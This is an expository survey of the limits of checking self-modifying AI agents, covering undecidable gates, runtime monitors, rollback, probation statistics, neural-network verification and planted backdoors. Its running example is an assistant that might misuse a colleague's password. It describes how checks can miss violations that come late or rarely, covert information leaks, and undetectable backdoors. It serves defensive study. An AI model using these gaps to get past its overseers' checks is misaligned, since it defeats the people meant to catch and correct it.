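No searcher can perform this task for every generator, even though it looks easier. The proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a program $q$ and whose other proposals are all copies of the current agent, which scores 0. Program $q$ runs the searcher on this same generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks $q$ and 1 otherwise.

If the searcher picks $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it returns a copy of the current agent, that is not an improvement either. If it reports that it found no improvement, it is wrong, because $q$ then scores 1. The generator contains $q$ and $q$ refers to the generator, so the construction is circular as before and again depends on Kleene's theorem.

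Moser and colleagues provide versions of both proofs, and of the main result on bounded search, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. This makes a mistake in the logic unlikely, though it doesn't show that the model fits any real agent.

### Random, hidden and changing gates

Tossing coins doesn't make a gate harder to defeat, even though the candidate can't compute the verdict beforehand. Suppose that such a gate accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3, and finishes whatever the coins show. For any candidate, there are then only finitely many sequences of tosses, so a computer can run the gate on all of them and add up the probabilities of those that lead to acceptance.

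For example, if the gate tosses three fair coins and six of the eight equally likely sequences lead to acceptance, the probability of acceptance is 0.75. A new gate that accepts whenever this probability is at least one half would use no coins and never be wrong. The earlier theorem rules out such a gate, so the random gate can't exist either. Moser and colleagues note that the conclusion also holds if the gate merely finishes with probability one.

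Hiding the gate's code prevents a proposer from deliberately writing the candidate that defeats it. This may be a good defence against a particular attacker, but it cannot make the gate both sound and complete, because the candidate still exists and an honest proposer could in principle come across it. Giving the gate a memory of earlier cases cannot do so either, because each state of the memory defines an ordinary gate that some candidate defeats.

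The theorems do not apply to gates that consult a person, because Moser and colleagues do not count such gates as computable procedures. This exemption is not evidence that a person could classify every change correctly.

### What a time limit restores

A change can be decided when the gate has to judge only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can compute this score by running the program for $T$ steps. The searcher also needs a limit $B$ on the number of proposals and a limit $T_E$ on the time the generator may spend on each one.

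Moser and colleagues' searcher first computes the current agent's bounded score. It then goes through the proposals in order, skips any that take too long to generate, and returns the first one that scores higher. With limits of one million steps per program, 10,000 steps per generation and 100 proposals, it simulates at most 102 million steps. Measured by the bounded score, the searcher is sound, and it is weakly complete if the generator produces each of the $B$ proposals in time.

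The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search before answering. That search includes simulating the candidate itself for up to $T$ steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can grow with the size of the agent, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

With Moser and colleagues' score, a program that outputs 1 within the time limit does succeed at the task, and the limit only causes the searcher to overlook slow successes. For a prohibition, a time limit is dangerous because the check can miss later violations. An assistant that waits until step $T+1$ to use Tom's password would pass a check of the first $T$ steps.

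Similar guarantees hold for agents that interact with their surroundings, but only if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations and runs for a fixed number of steps. The gate must also be able to calculate the exact probability of each observation, which nobody can do for the replies Tom might send to Maria's assistant. If the gate can only approximate the scores, it can still accept a change when the estimated gain exceeds the known margin of error.

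### A rising score and a falling one

Even where these guarantees hold, they cover one change at a time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which each new version has a higher bounded score than the one before but a lower true score. The bounded score counts the tasks an agent completes correctly within the time limit, and the true score also includes correct answers that arrive later.

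With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Version | Correct within the limit (bounded score) | Correct but late | Wrong | Correct at any time (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the agent fast at one slow task and unable to do another. The gate counts the gain but not the loss, because the lost task was already failing the time limit. After three changes, an agent that could do all six tasks slowly can do only three, but quickly. In general, with $2k$ tasks, $k$ such changes raise the bounded score from 0 to $k$ and halve the true score.

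The construction involves no self-reference or deception. It shows that even a gate that judges the bounded score perfectly can't prevent this drift, but not that real agents drift in this way. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough for the slow answers. A supervisor would then need a restore point from before the decline, not just from before the latest change. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

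### Updates to running software

A similar limit applies to installing a new version of a program without stopping it. *A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) gives a general definition of a valid online change and shows that validity is undecidable in general.

*Formalizing Dynamic Software Updating* (Bierman, Hicks and colleagues, 2003) details the definition. A running program consists of its code and its state, which includes the contents of its memory. An update supplies new code and a function that converts the old state into a new one. The update is valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new code could have reached after starting normally.

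Gupta and colleagues used a reduction from the halting problem to prove that update validity is undecidable. To see how such a reduction can work, suppose the converted state carries a mark that the new code never produces after a normal start. When the new code finds the mark, it runs machine $i$. If machine $i$ stops, the code erases the mark and restarts normally. The update is therefore valid if and only if machine $i$ stops.

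The definition of a valid update is questionable. Bierman and colleagues imagine an update that adds times to the entries in a server's log. Old entries have no recorded time, so the update leaves that field blank. The new code would never leave the time blank, so as long as the old entries remain, the program never reaches a state that the new code could have produced. The update is therefore invalid under the definition, even though it is sensible.

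Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012) show in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* that the definition can also be too permissive. One release of vsftpd, a file server, introduced a limit on the number of connections from a single computer. Under the definition, an update that kept existing connections above the limit could be invalid, while one that disconnected every user would be valid. They conclude that programmers should state which behaviour each update has to preserve, because no single definition of correctness suits every update. Even a supervisor that could always correctly decide whether a change met a general definition of validity could therefore reject good changes and accept harmful ones.

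### Gates that refuse what they cannot settle

None of these theorems rules out a gate that is sound but incomplete. After proving their undecidability result, Gupta and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for an update to be valid. Their analysis compares the old and new code to find points where the update is certainly valid. According to Bierman and colleagues, it covered C programs without functions or dynamically allocated memory, and could handle only a rearrangement of the same algorithm, not a change in what the program does.

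In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues later studied updates to programs that were still running. They applied updates from successive releases of three server programs at every distinct moment during a set of tests. With no restriction on timing, 13% of 14.2 million test executions failed.

One common rule forbids an update while any function that it changes is still running. This rule let through about 495 failures and allowed updates at 59% of the moments when they were harmless. A looser rule, which checks whether the remaining old code would use anything whose type has changed, allowed updates at 68% of the harmless moments but let through about 49,000 failures. The researchers observed no failures with a third rule, which allows updates only at the start of each event-processing loop, the part of the program that handles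 one request after another. But this rule allowed updates at just 0.14% of the harmless moments.

The strictest rule was still practical, because the next permitted moment usually came within a millisecond. A gate that judges the content of a change doesn't have this advantage, because if it rejects a good rule for Maria's assistant, it will still reject that rule a millisecond later. Passing every test also doesn't prove that the rule is sound.

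A gate can obtain such a guarantee by requiring a formal proof with each change and checking it mechanically, provided the proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many genuine improvements. A computer could try every possible proof and so list all the changes the gate would accept. No computer can list all the genuine improvements, because that would require confirming that certain programs never succeed, however long they run. The gate's list must therefore omit some improvements, and it must omit infinitely many, because a finite number could be added by hand to complete the list.

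The loss may matter little if nobody would propose the missing changes. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many of them, but not how often a working agent would propose one.

A supervisor can also restrict the kinds of change it considers. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Theorem 7 may no longer apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of transformations. Suppose the assistant's login routine reads only from a store of Maria's own credentials, and the assistant may change itself only by removing entries from that store. The gate then only has to check that an edit does nothing but remove entries, which is a textual property. The gate is sound and complete for this class of changes, but an assistant limited to them could never learn a better way to file expenses.

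Engineers can also check a single update to a specific program. Hayden, Magill and colleagues wrote a tool that combines an old program and its update into one program, which simulates installing the update at any permitted point. Existing analysis tools can then check whether the combined program satisfies a specified property, for instance that a database still returns the values users stored before the update.

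They tried this on updates for six releases of Redis, a widely used database, and on several smaller programs written for the purpose. Otter, a tool that explores many possible executions at once but not all of them, analysed every program, often in under a minute. Thor, a verification tool that gives stronger assurance, verified properties of many of the smaller programs. Both tools found errors in faulty updates, including some the researchers had made by accident. Checking a combined program took about four times as long on average as checking a single version.

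## What a supervisor can catch by watching and then reverting

Each assistant has a stored number, and after its update, assistant $i$ logs in as Tom if machine $i$ ever stops. No procedure can work out in advance which of these assistants will still be safe after the update. But the guard on the browser can block every such login as it happens, without knowing beforehand whether machine $i$ will stop.

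The guard watches one run instead of predicting all possible runs. If assistant 12 tries to log in as Tom on day 90, the update was bad. If it hasn't tried by then, the guard can't tell whether it ever will, because machine 12 may stop on day 91 or never. Waiting can therefore show that a safety property has been violated, but not that it never will be.

### Monitors that stop a run

Fred Schneider, who had defined safety properties with Bowen Alpern, later studied what a monitor can enforce by watching. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that see only the steps of the current run and stop it when the next step would break the requirement. Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that a run $\sigma$ is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce a requirement only if three conditions hold:

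- The system meets the requirement exactly when each of its runs, taken alone, is acceptable.
- If a finite run $\tau$ is unacceptable, so is every continuation: $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$.
- Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps $i$: $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\; \neg\hat P(\sigma_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$.

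The second condition holds because the monitor cannot see future steps. A run might end right after $\tau$, so the monitor must stop it there, even if a later step would have corrected the violation.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The credential requirement qualifies, but the requirement that the assistant eventually answer every message does not.

The first condition excludes requirements about the flow of information. Suppose Maria's employer wanted Tom's password to have no influence on anything the assistant does. The assistant could break this rule without logging in as Tom, for instance by sending the bookkeeping agent a "yes" if the password begins with a capital letter. A monitor could recognise the leak only by comparing this message with what the assistant would have sent if Tom had chosen a different password. But the monitor observes only one run, in which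 "yes" looks like an ordinary message.

Schneider describes his monitors as security automata, which move between states as the run proceeds and stop it when no move is possible. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A similar automaton for Maria's assistant could permit logins until the assistant opens a message containing a password, then move to a state that permits everything except logins. If the assistant can find other people's passwords only in the mailbox, this automaton enforces the credential requirement, but it also blocks Maria's own logins for the rest of the run. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, but may stop acceptable runs.

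A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the time is up. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors with more options. An edit automaton sits between a program and the outside world, and can let an action through, suppress it, insert actions of its own or stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues call it sound if everything it lets out obeys the requirement, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that was already acceptable. Transparency corresponds to completeness in a gate.

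Their main example is a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take, but may pay before or after taking them. The automaton withholds whichever action comes first and releases both together when the purchase is complete. If a customer takes apples and then does anything other than pay for them, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the purchase. A monitor that could only stop the run would have no correct response to the first action, because the customer might or might not go on to complete the purchase.

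The same method works for any requirement that a computer can check on a finished run, as long as every run eventually ends. The automaton holds back each action and checks whether the run so far is acceptable. If it is, the automaton releases all the actions it is holding. It therefore releases an acceptable run in full and an unacceptable run only up to its last acceptable point.

This surprisingly strong result depends heavily on the assumption that runs end. An office assistant may run indefinitely, and then an automaton that waited for the end would never release anything. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to endless runs and showed that edit automata can enforce all safety properties, with one trivial exception, as well as some liveness properties and some requirements that are neither.

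Holding actions back adds little for the plain credential requirement, because nothing that happens after the assistant logs in as Tom can make that login acceptable. It would help more if Maria's employer allowed the assistant to use Tom's login as long as Tom confirmed the use by the end of the day. The monitor could then withhold the login until the confirmation arrived. But the assistant can't fill in the form until the site lets it in, so it would have to wait too.

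Ligatti and colleagues separately treat the case where the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before it sees the next one. Interactive programs often require this because they need a reply to one action before they can choose the next. Under that restriction, and with no limits on what the program might do next, a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce only safety properties, just like a monitor that can only stop the run.

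### Analysis, monitoring and rewriting

A supervisor can also analyse a program before it runs, or rewrite it so that it can't misbehave. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares these two methods with monitoring.

An analysis that always finishes with an answer can enforce exactly the decidable properties. Monitoring can enforce almost all of these and some undecidable ones, including the rule that a program never performs a forbidden action. However, an analysis finds violations before the program runs, while a monitor may find one very late and may then have to roll back a half-finished computation.

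Hamlen and colleagues also found that some requirements meet Schneider's conditions even though a monitor would detect a violation too late to prevent the harm. This remains true with the added condition that the monitor can compute its verdict on every finite run. Their example is a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back by force.

Something similar could happen with a purchasing login that the company assigns to one employee at a time. Maria's assistant is allowed to use the login until it announces that it has finished. The company then assigns the login to Tom. Suppose nobody can end the assistant's open session. If the assistant uses the login again, a monitor can recognise the violation, but Tom already has the login and his work may collide with Maria's. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the assistant makes its announcement,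 whether it would ever use the login again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

Rewriting can enforce some requirements that no monitor can. A rewriter must always produce a program that obeys the requirement, and if the original program already obeyed it, the rewriter must leave its behaviour essentially unchanged. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a secret file whose existence must not affect what an untrusted program does. A monitor can't enforce this, since it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can alter the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to it.

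Maria's IT department could do the same with the assistant's mail tool by making it skip every message that contains a password. Then no search rule the assistant wrote would find Tom's password in the mailbox. But this depends on the filter recognising passwords, and it might miss one written as "same as the bike shed, plus 7". The assistant must also be unable to edit the mail tool.

### When watching and reverting works

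Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes monitors that only report violations, monitors that prevent them, and monitors that let them happen and then act to limit the damage. He calls the last kind runtime adaptation and notes that its remedies need not correct the original misbehaviour. Rolling back a rule after a forbidden login is runtime adaptation, whereas the browser guard and the Simplex architecture act before a violation occurs.

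A supervisor that reverts after the fact therefore depends on several conditions, the first of which is that it can see the violation. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that a monitor's definition of "send" has to include them all. The guard on the browser misses a script that contacts the expenses site directly. A username check also fails for an access token with no name attached, unless the supervisor knows whose token it is.

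The effects must also be reversible, or the supervisor must have held them back. The supervisor can delete a draft report in the assistant's own folder, but it can't undo a login because, as Ligatti and colleagues put it, there is no way to "un-access" a resource. Even where recovery is possible, it may be incomplete.

Finally, the supervisor needs a restore point from before the bad change, and that version must have the required property. If the assistant changes itself once a week and the supervisor keeps the last ten restore points, the supervisor loses the last clean version ten weeks after the bad change. Keeping every version avoids this, but going back six months also discards six months of good changes, unless the supervisor can identify the bad change and remove only that one.

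As with any gate, the assistant must also be unable to change the monitor or the restore points. Schneider adds that the monitor must be able to stop the program.

### How long to watch

Many supervisors put a change on probation. If nothing goes wrong during a fixed number of tasks, they accept the change and perhaps discard the old version. Any fixed probation can be too short, because a change that first causes a violation on task $n+1$ will pass a probation of $n$ tasks.

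A rule can break the requirement only after its probation without any deception. For example, the assistant might search for other people's passwords only when it files the annual tax summary, and a probation from March to May would never include that task. Choosing the probation's length at random would stop an assistant from timing its behaviour exactly, but it wouldn't catch a violation that comes after the longest probation the supervisor might choose.

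Rare faults cause trouble even when they can occur at any time. Suppose a new rule leads to a forbidden login once in 5,000 tasks on average, with the same chance on every task and no connection between tasks. The probability that it passes a 1,000-task probation is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.82.$$

The 1,000-task probation would miss this fault about 82% of the time. At 40 tasks a day, the assistant would finish it in five working weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the supervisor would have to watch about 15,000 tasks, which would take 75 working weeks. If the supervisor kept only ten weekly restore points, the last clean version would be deleted before the fault was seen about 67% of the time.

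These figures assume that the supervisor notices every violation. If it notices only half, it sees one violation per 10,000 tasks on average, and the fault goes unnoticed through a 1,000-task probation about 90% of the time.

The calculation can also run the other way, from a clean record to a limit on the failure rate. After $n$ tasks without a violation, the 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

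$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean tasks, $p$ is about 0.3%. A higher failure rate would have produced a violation during the probation at least 95% of the time. But at a rate of 0.3%, an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a year could still make about 30 forbidden logins a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, the supervisor would need about three million clean tasks, or 300 years of the assistant's work.

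A rule that fails once in 50 tasks would almost never complete a thousand tasks without failing, so a thousand clean tasks are good evidence against such a rule. They are only weak evidence against a fault that would be unacceptable even once a year. The figures also apply only if later tasks resemble those in the probation and the assistant behaves the same way after the probation ends.

Overlapping probations make it harder to tell which change caused a violation. An assistant that changes itself every week makes four more changes during a five-week probation. If a forbidden login then occurs, any of the five changes could be responsible, or two of them in combination. The supervisor can revert all five and lose the good ones, or remove them one at a time and risk another forbidden login while it searches for the cause.

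### The price of holding actions back

Holding actions back means that a violation discovered late does less harm. If nothing the assistant does under a new rule leaves the company's systems during probation, the supervisor can discard all of it after finding a violation. But Maria's first expense report would then wait five weeks, and tasks that need a reply from outside couldn't proceed.

A supervisor can reduce the delay by holding back only the actions it can't reverse. The assistant could read mail and prepare drafts immediately, while its outgoing messages and finished reports waited until the evening. This protects Maria only against problems that somebody notices by then. If Tom discovers a report under his name when he reads his monthly statement, it was sent weeks earlier.

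How long it is worth waiting therefore depends on when the evidence arrives. A forbidden username is visible in the login, so the guard only has to hold the login while it checks the username. Tom's confirmation may take a day, and an auditor's objection may take a year.

Waiting can also break other requirements. Hamlen and colleagues argue that a mechanism enforces a policy only if its own interventions comply with that policy. Suppose a report is due within five working days and must not go out before an auditor approves it. If the auditor takes ten days, the supervisor must either release the report unapproved or miss the deadline.

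## The cost of checking a finite system

The proofs of undecidability rely on programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory, so a natural reply is to build systems that can do neither. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a requirement. They therefore argue that engineers should build systems that are certain to halt, starting from parts with proven properties.

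### Systems built to halt

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input has $L$ bits, a verifier can run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and check each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether it is acceptable. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, though Melo and colleagues concede that the search is intractable. They suggest instead a filter that runs the judge on each output during use and substitutes a harmless answer for any output the judge rejects. Like the guard on Maria's browser, the filter needs no prediction, though writing the judge is still the hard part.

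Calling a language model in a loop, as an agent does, can undo the guarantee. Nothing in the model ensures that the agent ever stops, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss a violation that takes several outputs to carry out. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want about $2^5$ final states, few enough for experts to examine one by one. They give $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable amount of checking, though a million computers that each checked a billion cases per second would need 38 years to finish.

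The verifier needs a limit on the inputs as well as a guarantee that the program halts. The earlier programs $r_i$ halt on every input, yet no algorithm can decide which of them ever return 12. A network with a fixed input size has such a limit, and so does an agent with a fixed total number of steps, because it can read only a bounded amount of input before it stops.

### One machine or every machine

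Gumbau Mezquita replies that exhaustive search can settle whether a particular finite system is safe, but no algorithm can decide for every design whether it is safe on all finite hardware.

His argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine, one can write a logical sentence describing a finite table that records each step of the machine's run from start to stop. Some finite table fits that description if and only if the machine eventually stops. An algorithm that could tell whether a sentence is false of every finite table would therefore solve the halting problem.

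Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying system needs this wider guarantee because its next change may produce any finite configuration. It seems doubtful that Maria's employer needs it. The supervisor can reject any change that would take the assistant beyond a fixed amount of memory, which leaves finitely many configurations, and it can check each version when the assistant proposes it. The wider guarantee would be necessary only for someone who wanted a single certificate today for all future versions, however large. Some designs allow even that to be proved. For example, the invariant for the assistant's login routine holds for a password store of any size.

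His claim that checking one finite system is PSPACE-hard matters more to a deployer. It holds because he lets the requirement vary and allows very complicated ones, and he notes that many requirements are easier to check. He also claims that the hardest ones have no sub-exponential procedure if P, the class of questions that computers can answer quickly, differs from PSPACE, but this doesn't follow. The assumption only rules out methods whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the input's size $n$. A method that took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps would be slower than that but still faster than exponential. For $n = 1{,}024$ it would take about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with about $10^{308}$ for $2^n$.

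### Where the cost comes from

Suppose a rule in the assistant's file depends on $n$ yes-or-no facts, such as whether a site refused Maria's login and whether a message came from a colleague. The rule has $2^n$ cases. A supervisor that checks a million cases per second would take about 18 minutes to check every case for 30 facts, and about 36,500 years for 60 facts.

Comparing the new rule with the old one doesn't avoid this difficulty. Engineers can represent each rule as a circuit that turns the $n$ facts into a yes or a no. Deciding whether two circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP. A single input on which the circuits differ shows that they aren't equivalent, but no known kind of proof of equivalence is always as short.

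A small edit can be as hard to check as a large one. For example, a rule might let the assistant use any password it finds if exceptions are switched on and some complicated condition $F$ holds. While exceptions are off, the assistant is safe. If an edit switches them on, the new version is safe only if no combination of facts makes $F$ true. Deciding whether some combination makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-complete (in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP). In the worst case, it doesn't help the supervisor that the old version was safe and the edit changed only one word. This is the finite counterpart of the example of assistants with stored numbers.

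More memory makes a system harder to check. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. Each extra bit of memory can double the number of states, and combining separate parts multiplies their numbers of states. If Maria's assistant, the bookkeeping agent and the expenses site can each be in 1,000 states, together they can be in up to a billion. Engineers call this state explosion. Model checkers reduce it by treating states that behave alike as one, or by leaving out details that can't affect the requirement. Both methods work best when the parts interact little.

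### Neural networks

A change to a model's weights is harder to inspect than a change to a rule, because no line in the weights corresponds to "search the mailbox". Verifiers for neural networks try to prove a statement of the form

$$\forall x \in X:\ \Phi(x) \notin S,$$

where $\Phi$ is the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $S$ a set of unsafe outputs. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof that finding a violation is NP-complete, and showed that it remains so for networks with a single hidden layer.

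The reason is that a small network can encode a SAT problem. Give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. For a clause such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", add a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1-c))$. With inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Two outputs then settle the matter:

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j (\text{output of clause neuron } j), \qquad y_2 = \sum_i \big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

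The second output is 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The network can therefore produce $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ together only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that could always quickly tell whether the network can produce that pair of outputs could also solve SAT quickly.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are even harder to check because they accept inputs of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a transformer that classifies text accepts any input at all. With idealised arithmetic, the question is undecidable. If the verifier considers only inputs up to a given length, the question is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run, and NP-complete when running time is measured against that length. With fixed-precision numbers and no limit on length, it is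 decidable but at least as hard as everything in NEXPTIME, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers accept the same inputs, which is closer to property preservation. It proves that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case solving it needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformers. This result does not depend on the unproven belief that P and NP differ, as the hardness of SAT does.

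A real language model has a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, but there are far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ messages of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier limited to querying the model must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. To use fewer queries, it needs to examine the model's internals or restrict the inputs to a set with a simple description.

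### What the tools can verify

Teams that write verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the main track solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%. The tool proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182.

The best tools first compute rough limits on each neuron's value. If these limits mean that a ReLU neuron is always on or always off, the tool can treat it as a linear function. If the neuron could be either, the tool may have to split the problem into two cases and start again on each, so $k$ undecided neurons can lead to $2^k$ cases.

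Most of the networks behind the 94% score were small. Almost a third of the problems concerned classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. In these problems, a language model turns a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier then labels. The verifier checks the classifier on every point in a box around the lists for several rewordings of the sentence, but it proves nothing about the language model. The largest network had 138 million parameters and accounted for 18 problems, some of which let only a single pixel of an image vary.

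The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, and the winner made one such error. The runner-up, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems without any. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary may count as a violation on one machine and not on another.

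Proofs about language models cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies limits on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs parts of its input, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Nothing in the competition comes close to a proof that a current model never types Tom's password, whatever Maria's mailbox contains. Such a proof would have to cover every layer and every possible mailbox.

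### Whether the rules make sense together

An assistant governed by written rules might instead check its own reading of them. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) models this as choosing one of two possible meanings for each of $n$ ambiguous terms, with constraints that exclude some combinations. Deciding whether any of the $2^n$ combinations satisfies every constraint is NP-complete, because each variable in a SAT problem can become a term and each clause a constraint.

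In Young's example, "helpful" means either giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Under one constraint, an assistant that gives users what they ask for must be able to record conversations. Under the other, an assistant that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings satisfy both constraints.

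The example is easy, and would stay easy with thousands of terms, because each constraint links only two terms and fast methods exist for such problems. The proof of hardness needs constraints that link three. Young's related suggestion is to write modular rules whose meanings depend on one another as little as possible, or rules in which each settled meaning determines the next.

Young also proposes treating a quick response to a complicated set of rules as proof that an AI system hasn't verified them completely. That inference is too strong, because checking can be hard in the worst case but quick for a particular set of rules. For example, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations for 20 terms in about a second.

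Consistency is a weak requirement, since a reading in which a password mailed to Maria counts as her own may satisfy every constraint in the rule file. Young therefore poses a stricter question, whether all the consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is harder. In the three-term example, the five consistent readings disagree about every term. Young thinks an assistant that finds such a disagreement should stop or ask a person. This seems sensible for Maria's assistant, since she could settle the meaning of "own" in one sentence.

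### Finding the change that caused a violation

Checking also takes more work when a supervisor has kept more changes. Suppose the assistant has made 64 changes since it was last known to be safe, the current version breaks the requirement, and the supervisor has a restore point for each version. The supervisor can find the faulty change by a method programmers call bisection. It first tests the version after change 32. If that version is safe, the faulty change came later; otherwise it is among the first 32. Each test halves the list, so six tests find the change.

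Bisection depends on reliable tests. The rule causes a forbidden login once in 5,000 tasks, so the supervisor must run a bad version on about 15,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Six tests could take 90,000 tasks, or nine years of the assistant's ordinary work, although replaying tasks on many copies would be faster. If the first change introduced the rule, all six tested versions are bad, and the supervisor has only about a 74% chance of detecting all of them.

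Two changes may also be harmful only together. There are $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ pairs among 64 changes, but after a violation the supervisor can find the harmful pair in at most 12 tests. Bisection still finds the later change of the pair, because the violation first appears when that change is added. The supervisor can then keep that change in place and bisect the earlier ones. This works only if the supervisor can apply the changes in any combination and no other change hides the problem.

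The 2,016 pairs matter more when the supervisor wants to know beforehand which changes it could safely keep without the others. Testing all 64 together, as Tayebati and colleagues do with their active rules, covers only the full set. Suppose change 20 tells the assistant to search the mailbox for logins, and change 35 tells it to ignore all messages from colleagues. Together they keep Tom's password out of reach. Then Maria misses a meeting because the assistant ignored Tom's invitation, so the supervisor reverts change 35, and the search can now reach Tom's password. To rule out every such case by testing, the supervisor would have to try all $2^{64}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Restoring a whole earlier version avoids the problem, since that combination has at least been used before, but it discards every later improvement.

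### Faults that someone has hidden

People can also create hard cases deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester could discover by querying the model. For certain simple kinds of model, even an efficient tester who could read all the weights could not detect the backdoor.

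This result is of a stronger kind than NP-hardness, which means only that some cases are hard. It also depends on the trainer being skilled and malicious. An assistant that writes a careless rule after a failed login is not such a trainer, so the result applies mainly to changes that come from outside, such as new weights from a supplier.

Removing a fault can be easier than finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, studies ways to cancel backdoors without detecting them. For example, suppose a function $f$ should satisfy $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$, but someone has corrupted it on one input in a million. To find the right value for $x$, the user picks a random $r$ and computes $f(x+r) - f(r)$. Because $x+r$ and $r$ are each random on their own, the answer is wrong at most about twice in a million attempts, even if $x$ is a corrupted input.

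The method requires the user to know what form the correct function takes, and nobody knows this for an office assistant. A supervisor could do something cruder, such as returning the assistant to a trusted restore point every month, even if it has found nothing wrong. This would remove hidden faults, but also a month of useful changes.

### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness doesn't measure how often a change will be hard to check. SAT solvers routinely handle industrial cases with many thousands of variables because those cases have structure the solvers can exploit.

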